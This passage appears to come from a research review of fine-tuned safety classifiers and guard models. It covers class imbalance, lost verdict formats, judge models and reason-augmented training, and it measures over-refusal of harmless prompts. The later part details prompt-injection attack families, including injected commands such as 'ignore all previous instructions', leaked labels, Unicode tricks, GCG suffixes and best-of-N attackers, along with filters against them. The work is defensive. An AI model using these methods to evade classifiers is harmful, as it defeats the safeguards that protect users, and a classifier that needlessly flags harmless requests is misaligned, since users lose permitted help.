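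Single-token targets may add to the risk, though the evidence is thin. When the whole target is "safe" or "unsafe", a model can remove much of the loss just by learning which word is more common. In the example above, that cuts the loss from 0.693 to 0.325. But a short target clearly doesn't cause collapse by itself, since ten classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained with LoRA to write only a verdict all had balanced accuracies between 75.5% and 80.6%.

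### Class weights, resampling and thresholds

The standard remedy for imbalance is to make errors on the rare class count for more. If each safe prompt has weight w_s and each unsafe prompt w_u, the best constant probability of "safe" becomes

q = w_s n_s / (w_s n_s + w_u n_u)

where n_s and n_u are the numbers of prompts. With 90 safe prompts, 10 unsafe ones and weights of 1 and 9, this is 0.5. The model no longer gains anything by favouring the common label, but if it has found no signal in the text, it's still only guessing.

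Class weights help more when the model has learned to tell some prompts apart. In the weapons example, they raise the estimated chance of harm from 40% to 86% for the weapons prompts, and from 2.5% to 19% for the others. This gives the same verdicts as keeping the original probabilities and flagging every prompt above 10%. So for a model that estimates probabilities well, class weighting has nearly the same effect as moving the threshold, which needs no retraining.

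Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, used LoRA to train classifiers that predict whether a testing organisation rejected an exam question. The organisation had rejected 34% of the 52,759 questions. Their best model combined two classifiers and used class weights in its loss. It caught 64% of rejected questions and passed 81% of accepted ones, while a version without class weights caught 65% and passed 79%. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 had a far larger effect, with the weighted model catching 90% but passing only 42%. An imbalance of two to one is mild, so weights might matter more for a guard model if unsafe prompts are rare in its training data.

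Resampling repeats examples of the rare class, which has much the same effect as weighting them, but it can be overdone. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) found this with image classifiers in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. They trained on ten classes of clothing, some with 1,000 times as many examples as others. Choosing the best of four repetition rates raised accuracy on the rare classes by 2.6 to 36.9 points across six set-ups. The best rate was never 1,000, which would have made the classes equal in size. Each rare class had only six images, and repeating them doesn't add new information.

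Fang and colleagues studied a related failure called minority collapse. A network's last layer has one vector of weights for each class. They predicted mathematically, and confirmed in experiments, that the vectors of the rare classes merge once the imbalance between common and rare classes passes a certain finite ratio. For any input, the network then gives all the rare classes equal probability, though it may still separate them from the common ones. This requires at least two rare classes, so it can't happen in a classifier with only "safe" and "unsafe". It could affect a guard model that also names the type of harm, which might recognise that a prompt is dangerous but be unable to tell fraud from weapons.

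### Guard models trained on ordinary instructions

The most dramatic reported failure of a fine-tuned guard model, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), probably isn't majority-class collapse. They fine-tuned three guard models, compressed to 4 bits, on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca's everyday instructions, using LoRA at rank 8 for three epochs. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to classify each reply as a refusal, as compliance or, if it matched neither, as ambiguous.

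| Guard model | Outcome | Original | After fine-tuning | With their remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (IBM, 2B) | Refused | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| | Ambiguous | 15% | 100% | 20% |
| WildGuard (7B) | Refused | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| | Ambiguous | 65% | 90% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta, 8B) | Refused | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| | Ambiguous | 90% | 75% | 65% |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning can completely destroy a guard model's safety. They suggest that guard models are especially fragile because they store how harmful and harmless prompts differ in a few internal directions, which training easily overwrites. They compare Granite Guardian's 85-point fall with drops of about 55 points in general chat models, citing Qi, Zeng and colleagues. But Qi and colleagues used a different measure, and after fine-tuning on Alpaca they reported rises of 26 and 16 points in the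 share of the most harmful responses.

### The Fisher-weighted remedy

Their remedy penalises changes to the internal directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It works in three steps:

1. Run 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts (with some repeats) through the original guard model, and record its internal vectors at several layers.
2. At each layer, find the 32 directions that account for most of the variation in these vectors, after giving extra weight to the difference between the average harmful and average harmless vector.
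3. During fine-tuning, penalise movement along those directions.

The loss is

L = L_task + λ Σ ‖F ⊙ U(h − h₀)‖²

where the sum runs over the layers and the penalty is an average over the 80 prompts. Here h is the current internal vector, h₀ is the original one, U picks out the 32 directions, and F gives each direction its own weight (⊙ multiplies element by element). Despite the method's name, F comes from the size of the activations along each direction. Fisher information in the usual sense, as in the work by Guo and colleagues, comes from gradients.

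The strength of the penalty, λ, is supposed to adapt to how much the task and the penalty conflict. Every 20 steps, the method multiplies λ by 1 − 0.025s, where s is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. Training lasted about 190 steps, so λ started at 0.1 and must have stayed between 0.08 and 0.125, which made the method close to a fixed penalty in these experiments.

With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts, compared with 17 originally and none after ordinary fine-tuning. That improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is too large to be chance, but the improvements of three prompts for WildGuard and two for Llama Guard could easily be chance. Hossain and colleagues report no test of how well the protected models learned from the new data, so it's unclear how much, if at all, the penalty limits that learning.

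### Does this show that the guards stopped working?

The Llama Guard results suggest that the keyword search measured the wrong thing. By this measure, the original model refused only one harmful prompt in 20, and fine-tuning made it safer. Llama Guard normally replies with "safe" or "unsafe" and a category code, so a search for refusal phrases would miss a correct verdict of "unsafe" and could put it in the ambiguous group. The same problem may affect the other two models to some extent.

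The choice of training data also limits what we can conclude from the experiment. Hossain and colleagues have in mind a team that adapts a guard to a field such as medicine or law, presumably by training it on prompts labelled safe or unsafe. Alpaca instead pairs requests with helpful answers, so it trains the guard to answer prompts rather than classify them. It's not surprising that the guard then stops classifying them properly, and we can infer little from this about the effect of further training on safe/unsafe labels.

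The evidence of harm is better for WildGuard, which was tested on four collections of harmful prompts with Llama Guard as the judge. Attack success rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning, and was 3.6% with the penalty. These percentages fit 36, 67 and 14 successes out of 392 prompts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, they seem to measure whether WildGuard's own replies are harmful, while a guard is meant to detect harmful prompts. There is also no false-alarm rate on harmless prompts, so a guard that labeled every prompt "unsafe" would look like a success.

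The internal measurements for Granite Guardian need checking too. After fine-tuning, four of them are exactly 0.00, including the distance between harmful and harmless prompts and the similarity to the original model. Training could have erased the distinction, but a numerical fault that set the final layer's activations to zero would produce the same zeros. The size of the recovery is also uncertain. In one set of figures, the distance between harmful and harmless prompts returns to 93% of its original value (11.36 out of 12.19), but in another it returns to only 14% (2.80 out of 20.39). The second set may come from a simplified projection of the same data, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

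### A lost verdict format

After Granite Guardian was fine-tuned on Alpaca, all its replies were ambiguous, so the experiment doesn't show that it assigned every input to one class. Alpaca has no "safe" or "unsafe" labels, so there was no majority class to learn. The model more likely stopped giving verdicts in the expected format, and perhaps also lost its ability to recognise harm.

| | Collapse to one class | Loss of the verdict format |
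|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | A valid label, always the same one | Text with no readable label |
| Typical cause | Training on labels without learning to separate them | Training on some other kind of answer |
| What to look at | Label probabilities across inputs | The raw replies, then the label probabilities |
| Possible remedy | Different threshold, learning rate or class weights | Allow only the label tokens, or train on verdicts again |

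A developer can check whether a classifier has lost only its output format or also its ability to recognise harmful prompts by comparing the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" at the point where the verdict should begin, even if neither is the most likely next token. If "unsafe" is more probable relative to "safe" for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, only the format has been lost. If the relative probabilities are the same for every prompt, restoring the format will only produce a constant answer.

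Scoring can hide whether a classifier gives the same answer to everything or has stopped giving readable answers. Alderete and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it named neither label, but also reported these parse failures separately. For an 8-billion-parameter model that they prompted without training, parse failures made up 12.1% of its verdicts on forum prompts and almost none on some other collections. In a deployed system, the effect depends on how the surrounding software handles a verdict it can't read. A guard that has lost the format acts like one that always answers "safe" if the software lets those prompts through, and like one that always answers "unsafe" if it blocks them.

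### Judges that became classifiers

Some fine-tuned models have the opposite problem and can't switch from the format they were trained on. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four judge models, which are fine-tuned to grade other models' answers, in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. The judges did well on their own test sets, sometimes better than GPT-4. But Prometheus, which had learned to score one answer at a time, chose the better of two answers only 24.6% of the time on another judge's test. This rose to 54.2% when the researchers had it score each answer separately and compared the scores.

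New instructions also had little effect on the judges. Auto-J's accuracy at spotting toxic messages was 87.4% with a prompt about toxicity and 87.7% with its original, general prompt. Two other judges still gave their verdict first when prompted to explain their reasoning before it. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that can't hold a conversation, on the same data as one of the judges. It scored 81.3% on that judge's test, against 82.2% for a 7-billion-parameter language model trained in the same way. *CLSGen* (2026) reports that training a language model only to classify also makes the text it generates worse.

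These judges' answers still depended on the input, so they hadn't collapsed. On pairs where the worse answer was more fluent or detailed, they picked the better answer only 17–47% of the time. A judge that always chose the first answer would score about 50% if the order were random, so a score far below that means the judge was reliably responding to the wrong feature. An attacker could exploit this by making a bad answer look polished, which wouldn't work on a classifier that ignores its input.

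Huang and colleagues found a partial remedy that leaves the judge unchanged. They measured the judge's uncertainty about each verdict, corrected for its base model's uncertainty, and sent the less certain half of the items to GPT-4. This raised average accuracy across four tests from 69.7% with JudgeLM alone to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% with GPT-4 alone.

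## Does the form of a safety classifier's answer affect its robustness?

When Alderete and colleagues trained a small classifier to follow its verdict with a one-sentence reason, it became more accurate on unfamiliar prompts and flagged far fewer harmless ones. Giving the verdict as a pair of scores instead of a word made little difference. The evidence that giving a reason helps a classifier catch more jailbreaks is weaker.

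### One model, three forms of answer

Alderete and colleagues used two models from the Ettin family, each with about 400 million parameters. The models share their pretraining data, but one is an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once and can't generate text, and the other is a decoder, which reads from left to right and can generate text. The researchers trained both on 29,095 prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset, which people had labeled safe or unsafe, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning.

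The decoder learned to answer in one of three formats. With a classification head, a small new layer gives each label a score. With a generated verdict, the model writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its next word. In the third format, it writes the verdict and then a sentence explaining it. For a question about local traffic, for example, the explanation was that the user wants traffic information to plan a journey. Ministral 3 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote these explanations after seeing each prompt and its label.

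The researchers trained each combination with 15 random seeds, or nine for the models that wrote reasons, and chose their main analyses before the runs. All six researchers are affiliated with Fiddler AI, a company that sells AI monitoring, though several of their results reflect poorly on small trained classifiers.

The table compares the LoRA-trained decoder with Ministral given instructions but no extra training. The first three rows give balanced accuracy, and all numbers are percentages.

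| Test | Head | Verdict | Verdict and reason | Untrained 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 (held-out prompts) | 78.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 76.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 54.5 | 55.7 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| ToxicChat | 75.4 | 76.8 | 84.5 | 80.2 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 61.7 | 66.0 | 29.1 | 2.6 |
| Toxic prompts caught | 78.4 | 81.8 | 88.4 | 94.7 |

The last two rows come from OR-Bench, which has harmless prompts that look harmful and a smaller set of toxic ones.

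The classification head and the generated verdict performed about equally well. On held-out Aegis prompts, they differed by 0.67 points (95% interval −0.78 to 2.12). Alderete and colleagues had expected the generated verdict to be harder to learn with LoRA, because LoRA freezes the layer that turns internal vectors into words. So not every change of format affects robustness, although training on JSON can weaken a chat model's refusals.

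### Did the reason make the classifier more robust?

Adding a reason clearly reduced over-refusal. The share of harmless prompts flagged fell by 36.9 percentage points (95% interval: 23.5 to 50.3). The interval is wide because over-refusal varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 13–18 points across the models that generated their verdicts. A team that trained only one model of each kind could get a very different result.

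An attack on a safety classifier succeeds when the classifier labels a harmful prompt as safe. On OR-Bench's toxic prompts, the attack success rate was 18.2% for the verdict-only control and 11.6% for the model compared with it, a robustness transfer of −6.6 points. This difference could be chance, because the share of toxic prompts caught had a standard deviation of 11–13 points between seeds.

The 13-point gain on WildJailbreak is much larger than the variation between seeds, but it doesn't directly measure resistance to jailbreaks because about half of the prompts are harmless and 38% are plain requests with no disguise. For the disguised harmful prompts alone, the intervals on the change in missed prompts are 34 to 38 points wide, too wide to establish an improvement. Much of the gain may therefore come from flagging fewer harmless prompts.

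The models that generated a verdict also received only the first 128 tokens of each prompt, and 81% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts are longer than that, so these models often classified an attack from only part of its text. This shouldn't favour either generated format, since both had the same limit. But it makes the comparison with the head models, which received 256 tokens, less fair on this test.

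There is better evidence on a crude character edit, typing the whole prompt in capitals. This cut the verdict-only model's accuracy on Aegis from 78.7% to 62.3% and the reason model's from 82.7% to 74.4%, so the reason model's lead grew from 4 points to 12.

### How can text after the verdict affect the verdict?

The reason can help only through training. A decoder writes from left to right, so it has already committed to a verdict v when it starts to explain it. At that point it has seen only the prompt x, and the verdict depends on p(v | x; θ), where θ stands for the weights. During training, however, the loss also covers the tokens of the reason, w₁, w₂ and so on:

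L = −log p(v | x; θ) − Σₜ log p(wₜ | x, v, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁; θ)

Both terms depend on the same weights, so learning to predict the reason can also change the verdict. To predict that a reason will mention planning a journey, the model needs to represent what the user asked for. It may then use the same representation to choose between "safe" and "unsafe".

The classifier can therefore stop after its first word in deployment and give exactly the same verdicts, with no extra delay. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a similarly designed guard model from Alibaba that gives its verdict in the first token and writes an explanation only when needed.

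Asking an untrained model for a reason had no such benefit. When Alderete and colleagues told the 8B model to follow its verdict with an explanation, its balanced accuracy stayed about the same on Aegis but fell from 77.7% to 73.2% on WildJailbreak and from 80.2% to 78.3% on ToxicChat.

### Replacing the reason with other text

A longer target gives the model more to learn from, regardless of its content. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Alderete and colleagues retrained the LoRA decoder with three substitutes for the real reason. The first used a fixed sentence, about as long as a real reason, after every verdict. The other two used real reasons taken from other prompts, in one case only prompts with the same label and in the other prompts with any label.

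| Text after the verdict | Accuracy on Aegis | Share of accuracy gain kept | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | – | 66.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 78.2% | None | 58.1% |
| Reason from any other prompt | 80.3% | 42% | 44.3% |
| Reason from a prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 60% | 40.7% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 100% | 29.1% |

The fixed sentence didn't improve accuracy, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. More surprisingly, reasons taken from random prompts preserved 42% of the accuracy gain and 59% of the reduction in over-refusal, even though these reasons don't describe the prompt being classified and may not match its label.

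The training loss may help explain this result. The model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps and then had almost nothing left to learn from it. Borrowed reasons stayed unpredictable, so they kept adding to the loss until the end of training. Alderete and colleagues suggest that LoRA may depend more than full fine-tuning on this continuing signal. They haven't tested the idea, which would require training models with both methods on the substitutes.

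The models trained on reasons taken from other prompts didn't learn to explain their verdicts. When the reasons came from prompts with the same label, the model wrote only one distinct sentence for every 23 prompts. When they came from any prompt, it wrote one for every 100 and usually gave the same sentence for both verdicts. A classifier can therefore benefit from this training even if its explanations are useless.

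The exact percentages are uncertain because Alderete and colleagues ran the substitutes on a later version of their software. A shift of 0.16 points between versions would remove the clear gain from reasons borrowed from any prompt, and their checks couldn't rule out a shift that small for LoRA.

### Why a new threshold can't fix a bad ranking

The 8B model, which was not fine-tuned as a classifier, did worse than most of the small classifiers on Aegis but much better on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench. It scored 73–78% on WildJailbreak across three prompting methods, while the best small classifier, a fully fine-tuned encoder, scored 69.6%. Its over-refusal rate was low even though it caught 93–95% of toxic prompts. The comparison can't show that fine-tuning caused the small models' weakness, because the 8B model is about 20 times larger, comes from another model family and may have seen the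 test prompts during pretraining.

A classifier with a classification head gives each prompt a score s(x) and flags it if s(x) is above a threshold τ. Raising τ can reduce over-refusal because the classifier flags fewer prompts, but it doesn't change how the classifier ranks them. If a harmless prompt scores 0.8 and a harmful one 0.6, any threshold low enough to catch the harmful prompt also flags the harmless one.

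ROC-AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen unsafe prompt higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| ROC-AUC | LoRA decoder, head | Fully fine-tuned encoder, head | Untrained 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.871 | 0.927 | 0.862 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.560 | 0.773 | 0.903 |
| ToxicChat | 0.835 | 0.925 | 0.951 |
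| OR-Bench | 0.653 | 0.918 | 0.994 |

On WildJailbreak, the LoRA decoder ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance. When Alderete and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to catch as many toxic OR-Bench prompts as the 8B model did, the encoder flagged 30% of harmless prompts and the worst classifier flagged 87%.

The benefit of adding a reason doesn't look like a threshold effect either. The reason model flagged far fewer harmless prompts and, on average, caught slightly more toxic ones. Raising the threshold for flagging prompts without changing their ranking can't catch more toxic ones, so the reason model probably ranked prompts better. Alderete and colleagues have no ROC-AUC for the trained models that generate verdicts, because they recorded only the word each model wrote. They could have calculated it by comparing the probabilities of "safe"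 and "unsafe" as the first word, as they did for the 8B model.

The training data may also have encouraged over-refusal. Aegis includes a 5,000-row file that repeats prompts labelled unsafe, which raised the unsafe share of the training data to 59%, compared with 53% in the test set. All these results come from training only on Aegis, so another dataset might produce a classifier that over-refuses less.

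### LoRA or full fine-tuning?

At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2–3 points on Aegis in every answer format that didn't include a reason. On the encoder, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA scored 82.6%. Alderete and colleagues had decided in advance to call the methods equivalent only if the 90% interval on the difference fell entirely within 2 points either way. The interval was 1.2 to 3.0 points, so the result was inconclusive.

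Each method was then tested at six learning rates on separate validation data. The best rate for each was a quarter of the conventional one, but lowering the rate mattered much more for LoRA. In 15 new runs of each method at these rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The interval for the difference now ran from zero to 0.75 points in LoRA's favor, well within the margin. LoRA's standard deviation across seeds also fell from 2.0 to 0.65 points.

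Equal accuracy on familiar prompts doesn't guarantee equal robustness. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA on the encoder by 2.1 points on ordinary prompts and by 6.3 points when the prompts were typed in capitals. On the decoder with a head, full fine-tuning led by 2.8 points on ordinary prompts, but LoRA led by 2.9 points on prompts in capitals. The comparison at tuned learning rates covers only ordinary Aegis prompts, so it's unclear whether tuning would also remove the differences on prompts in capitals.

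Part of the benefit of writing a reason may also come from a poorly chosen learning rate for the model that gives only a verdict. When Alderete and colleagues halved the rate for the verdict-only LoRA decoder, its accuracy rose by 1.7 points, cutting the reason model's lead from 4.0 points to 2.3. They didn't retune the reason model, which might have improved as well. The check also didn't cover WildJailbreak or OR-Bench, where the reason appeared to help most. With full fine-tuning at its conventional learning rate, adding a reason raised accuracy by only 1.3 points on Aegis but by 11 on WildJailbreak.

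### Evidence from other guard models

At least one safety classifier before Alderete and colleagues' was trained to give a reason after its verdict, although they say they found none. In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard 3 to give a verdict and then a critique, and compared the result with a version trained on labels alone. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that were correct.

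| Test | Labels only | Verdict, then critique |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (same source as the training data) | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| ToxicChat | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| Average | 72.3 | 74.8 |

As with the small Ettin decoder, the benefit appeared mainly on prompts unlike the training data. A measure that covers all thresholds also improved on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, which suggests that the model ranks prompts better. Wen and colleagues report one score per model, so we don't know how much the results would change with another seed. Their study is still the closest thing to a replication, and it comes from a different team and uses a larger model and different training data.

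Most other work has put the reasoning before the verdict. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) reports that its 8-billion-parameter guard beat Llama Guard 3 by 20.8 points in F1, but the two models also had different training data. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) made a fairer comparison by training the same Llama model on the same dataset with and without reasoning.

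Average F1 was 83.2 for the label-only model and 84.1 for the one that reasoned first. A third model, trained to reason on half of the examples and answer directly on the other half, scored 84.7 when it answered directly. This is more evidence that training on reasons can help even when the model doesn't write them. The 1.5-point difference from the label-only model is small, but when Sreedhar and colleagues trained reasoning models on four different samples of 5,000 prompts, the models' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. Reasons cut to one sentence worked as well as long ones on standard tests, though not when the safety policy was new to the model.

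Training on reasoning gave no benefit in other controlled tests. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on the GuardReasoner data, with and without the reasoning. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), ordinary reasoning training lowered all 18 scores in the comparison, by between 0.2 and 28.6 points. The paper also presents its own method, which changes both the reasoning and the training loss, and which scored higher than training without reasoning. Its developers therefore had some interest in the ordinary method looking weak.

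The order of the verdict and the reasoning may explain part of the disagreement. A model trained to give its reasoning first learns to predict the verdict from the prompt and the reasoning together, so it never has to predict the verdict from the prompt alone. It does have to when the verdict comes first or when half of the training examples contain no reasoning. Alderete and colleagues cite work on other tasks in which training with the reasoning after the answer beat the opposite order on every model and dataset. None of these guard experiments changed only the order, so this explanation remains a guess.

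Reasoning written before a verdict can also have little influence on it. When Na had the reasoning guard write new reasoning for the same prompts, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports 2.5% for another guard. The reasoning may still have had an effect, because different versions could all have led the model to the same verdict.

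Reasoning first may be a disadvantage when a system can tolerate very few false alarms. With thresholds set to flag only 1% of harmless inputs, Na's reasoning guard caught 10.1% of harmful ones, while a smaller encoder trained on labels alone caught 44.8%. The reasoning guard's scores were bunched near 0 and 1, which made borderline cases hard to separate. The two models also differ in architecture, so reasoning may not be the only cause. But *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also reports that reasoning can raise accuracy while reducing the share of harmful content caught at strict thresholds. A team choosing between guards should compare them at the false-alarm rate it plans to use, because the guard with the better average F1 may catch fewer attacks at that rate.

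## Can training against one attack protect against others?

Training against one attack can protect a model against others, but mostly ones that look similar. In the most detailed experiment, training a small decision model on injected commands protected it against nearly all injected sentences with new wording, but barely helped against invisible or look-alike characters. Training it on typos and odd characters made it more vulnerable to large amounts of irrelevant text. Low average attack success rates also overstate the protection, because an attacker can try many versions of an attack and may design one for the defence in use.

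### Image classifiers

Researchers first studied this question in image classifiers. The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) tested this defence on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. A classifier trained against slight changes to every pixel got 71.0% of images right under that attack. The same classifier got 8.7% right when the attacker could choose between changing the pixels and rotating or shifting the image. A classifier trained on rotations and shifts got 0% right under the pixel attack.

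They also proved that this trade-off is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, a classifier predicts a label y, which is +1 or −1, from one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature, x₀, usually equals y. Each weak feature is mostly noise with a small average of yη, but together the weak features are informative about y. One attack can change every feature by up to 2η, which is enough to reverse the sign of each weak feature's average but hardly changes x₀. The other attack can make a total change of 2 across all features, which is enough to flip x₀ but too little to reverse the sum of the weak features.

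A classifier that relies on x₀ resists the first attack but fails against the second, while one that relies on the weak features does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier in this setting has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, no better than always giving the same answer. Real data are more complicated, and training on both attacks helped on CIFAR10. The classifier trained on both pixel changes and rotations classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker could choose between them, compared with the 71.0% that would have been possible without a trade-off.

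They also showed that a model can seem protected against an attack it wasn't trained against when it isn't. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a classifier trained against small changes to every pixel also seemed to resist attacks that make larger changes to fewer pixels. But those attacks used the classifier's gradients to choose their changes, and the training had flattened the gradients without removing the weakness. Attacks that didn't need gradients still broke the classifier.

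### Nonsense suffixes

Training a language model against one attack can give it some protection against another. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), the research organisation FAR.AI fine-tuned Pythia models with 7 million to 1 billion parameters to classify emails as spam or not and film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could add ten tokens to the end of the text. One attack tried random tokens, and the other was GCG, the gradient-based suffix search described earlier. Training began with 2,000 clean examples, and each round added 200 attacked ones.

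Training against random tokens also protected the larger models against GCG, but not the smaller ones. FAR.AI suggests that the larger models learned something more abstract, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. That would explain the transfer, since both attacks put nonsense in the same place, but it would also limit the protection to similar attacks. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would resist an attack that adds a fluent sentence or changes the middle of the text.

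Robustness also varied widely for reasons unrelated to the defence. Before adversarial training, changing the random seed or starting from a slightly earlier version of the pretrained model could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size.

### Training Laya on four attack families

The experiment by Khan and P, two Intel researchers, is a better test because it covers more kinds of attack and has a control fine-tune. They studied Laya, an open 421-million-parameter model that chooses between named options. *Verdict* (2026) credits Laya to Convai Innovations. Software may act on Laya's choice without anyone reading the text, so a sentence hidden in a support ticket could send the ticket to the wrong place.

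Khan and P started from the released model and trained it on 2,818 ordinary rows plus 761 extra ones. In the control, the extra rows were unchanged copies of existing rows. In five other models, they were the same copies with attacks added. Four of these models each learned from one family, and the fifth learned from all four:

- **Injected commands**, such as an instruction to ignore everything else and answer "neutral".
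- **Leaked labels**, such as "Label: neutral", with no command.
- **Character noise**, including typos, capitals, look-alike letters and invisible spaces.
- **Boilerplate**, meaning irrelevant but harmless notices before or after the text.

The test covered nine attack families that were left out of the training data. Three were injected sentences: commands with new wording, imitations of chat markup, and claims that a reviewer had already confirmed the answer. The others included Unicode tricks (unusual or invisible characters that weren't in the training set), disguised injections, and new boilerplate.

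Training on all four families cut the success rate of held-out injected sentences from 33.4% to 3.4%. The average success rate of Unicode tricks and new boilerplate fell only slightly, from 25.4% to 20.2%. Accuracy on unattacked text fell by 1.9 percentage points compared with the control, but the 95% interval runs from a 4.6-point loss to a 0.5-point gain, so there may have been no real loss.

The models trained on a single family show which examples produced these gains. The first row of the table gives the attack success rate against the control, and the other rows give the change from that rate in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that the attack succeeded less often.

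| Attacks in the extra training rows | New injected sentences | Disguised injections and floods naming an option | Unicode tricks | New boilerplate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 34.3% | 16.5% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Injected commands | −30.0 | −9.6 | −2.2 | +0.4 |
| Leaked labels | −29.1 | −11.1 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| Character noise | −4.5 | −2.0 | −3.7 | +6.2 |
| Boilerplate | −15.8 | −6.5 | −1.8 | −7.7 |
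| All four | −30.0 | −8.6 | −3.0 | −7.4 |

(The control's rates vary slightly between comparisons, because each covers only the items that both models got right without an attack.)

Training on injected commands protected the model against other injected sentences but had little effect on its robustness to boilerplate or Unicode tricks. The combined model did just as well against new injected sentences, even though only about half of its extra rows contained commands or leaked labels. A team that can add only a limited number of training examples might therefore do better to cover more families of attacks than to collect many examples of one.

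In Khan and P's experiment, training on commands reduced the success of commands by 22.1 points and that of the held-out families of injected text by an average of 21.9 points. They had predicted in writing beforehand that training on one family would help little with others.

### What did the model learn?

Khan and P think that training against one attack protects against others with the same surface form, in this case a sentence in the text that names an option. Leaked labels are good evidence for this because they contain no command, yet training on them made commands from the other training family 19.3 points less successful, about as large a reduction as for leaked labels themselves. The model therefore can't simply have learned to distrust phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". Their explanation also fits their finding that a command steers Laya only if it names an option.

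The boilerplate result is harder to explain this way. The notices contain no option names or instructions, but training on them cut the success of new injected sentences by 15.8 points. Perhaps the model learned to give less weight to text added before or after the real message, where most of the injections were. If so, training on commands should also have helped against boilerplate. It didn't, but a single sentence may be too short to teach the model to ignore 100 words. Moving the injected sentences to the middle of the text would be a good test. If boilerplate training no longer helped, position would be the likely explanation.

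Training on character noise gave the least protection, even against similar noise, whose success fell by only 5.8 points. It also made new boilerplate more effective, and the averages that Khan and P report imply that the success of the boilerplate used to train the other models rose by about 3.4 points. The two sets of boilerplate notices are worded differently, so a quirk of one notice is unlikely to explain the increases.

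It's unclear why this happened. The noisy rows may have taught the model to rely on text that looks damaged or out of place, because that text was the real message, whereas handling boilerplate requires the model to ignore such text.

For character attacks, cleaning the text seems to work better than training. Khan and P wrote a filter based only on the four attack families used in training. It removes invisible spaces, replaces look-alike letters and deletes known injection phrases. On an earlier fine-tuned version of Laya, it cut the success rate of held-out Unicode attacks from 34.9% to 23.7%. A broader filter cut the rate to 1.5%, but Khan and P wrote it knowing which attacks were in the test.

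Filters were much less effective against new sentences. The first filter reduced the success rate of the attacks it was written for by 72%, but reduced that of held-out sentences by only 27%. Training on all four families reduced the success rate of held-out sentences by about 90%. The invoice team could sensibly both clean up the characters and train the model to resist the sentences.

### An attacker who can try many strings

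The low average success rate after training is less reassuring if an attacker can try more than once. The attacker described earlier picks the best of 34 held-out strings for each item. The table also includes attackers who choose from fewer strings, and compares the model trained on all four families with the earlier fine-tuned version, which had no extra training rows.

| Strings the attacker can try | 1 | 5 | 10 | 34 |
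|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 23.2% | 53.9% | 65.3% | 87.0% |
| Trained on four families | 5.3% | 15.0% | 26.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained on four families, with the broader filter | 2.8% | 9.5% | 14.7% | 34.6% |

Training reduced success by 77% for an attacker with one try, but by only 33% for an attacker with all 34 strings. If each string independently had probability p of working, at least one of N would work with probability

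1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of the 34 strings had an independent 5.3% chance of success on each item, at least one string would succeed on about 84% of items. The actual figure was only 57.9% because the successes were concentrated on the same vulnerable items.

The calculation assumes the attacker can see Laya's probabilities and always picks the best string. Someone sending a single fake support ticket couldn't do that. But all 34 strings were written in advance, and an attacker who could search for new ones might do better. Khan and P didn't test attacks that use gradients or a learned search.

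The results may also not apply to other models or to real text. All 566 test items were synthetic, with labels from language models, and every model was a version of Laya. Most families had five or fewer templates, written by the same people who designed the defences. Each adversarially trained model had only one training run, so changes of 2 or 3 points could easily be noise. The 30-point reduction for injected sentences is far too large to be noise.

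Even the control was trained on 109 rows with written injections, which were part of the ordinary training data. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of adding more attack examples to data that already contained some.

### Prompt-injection defences for models that write text

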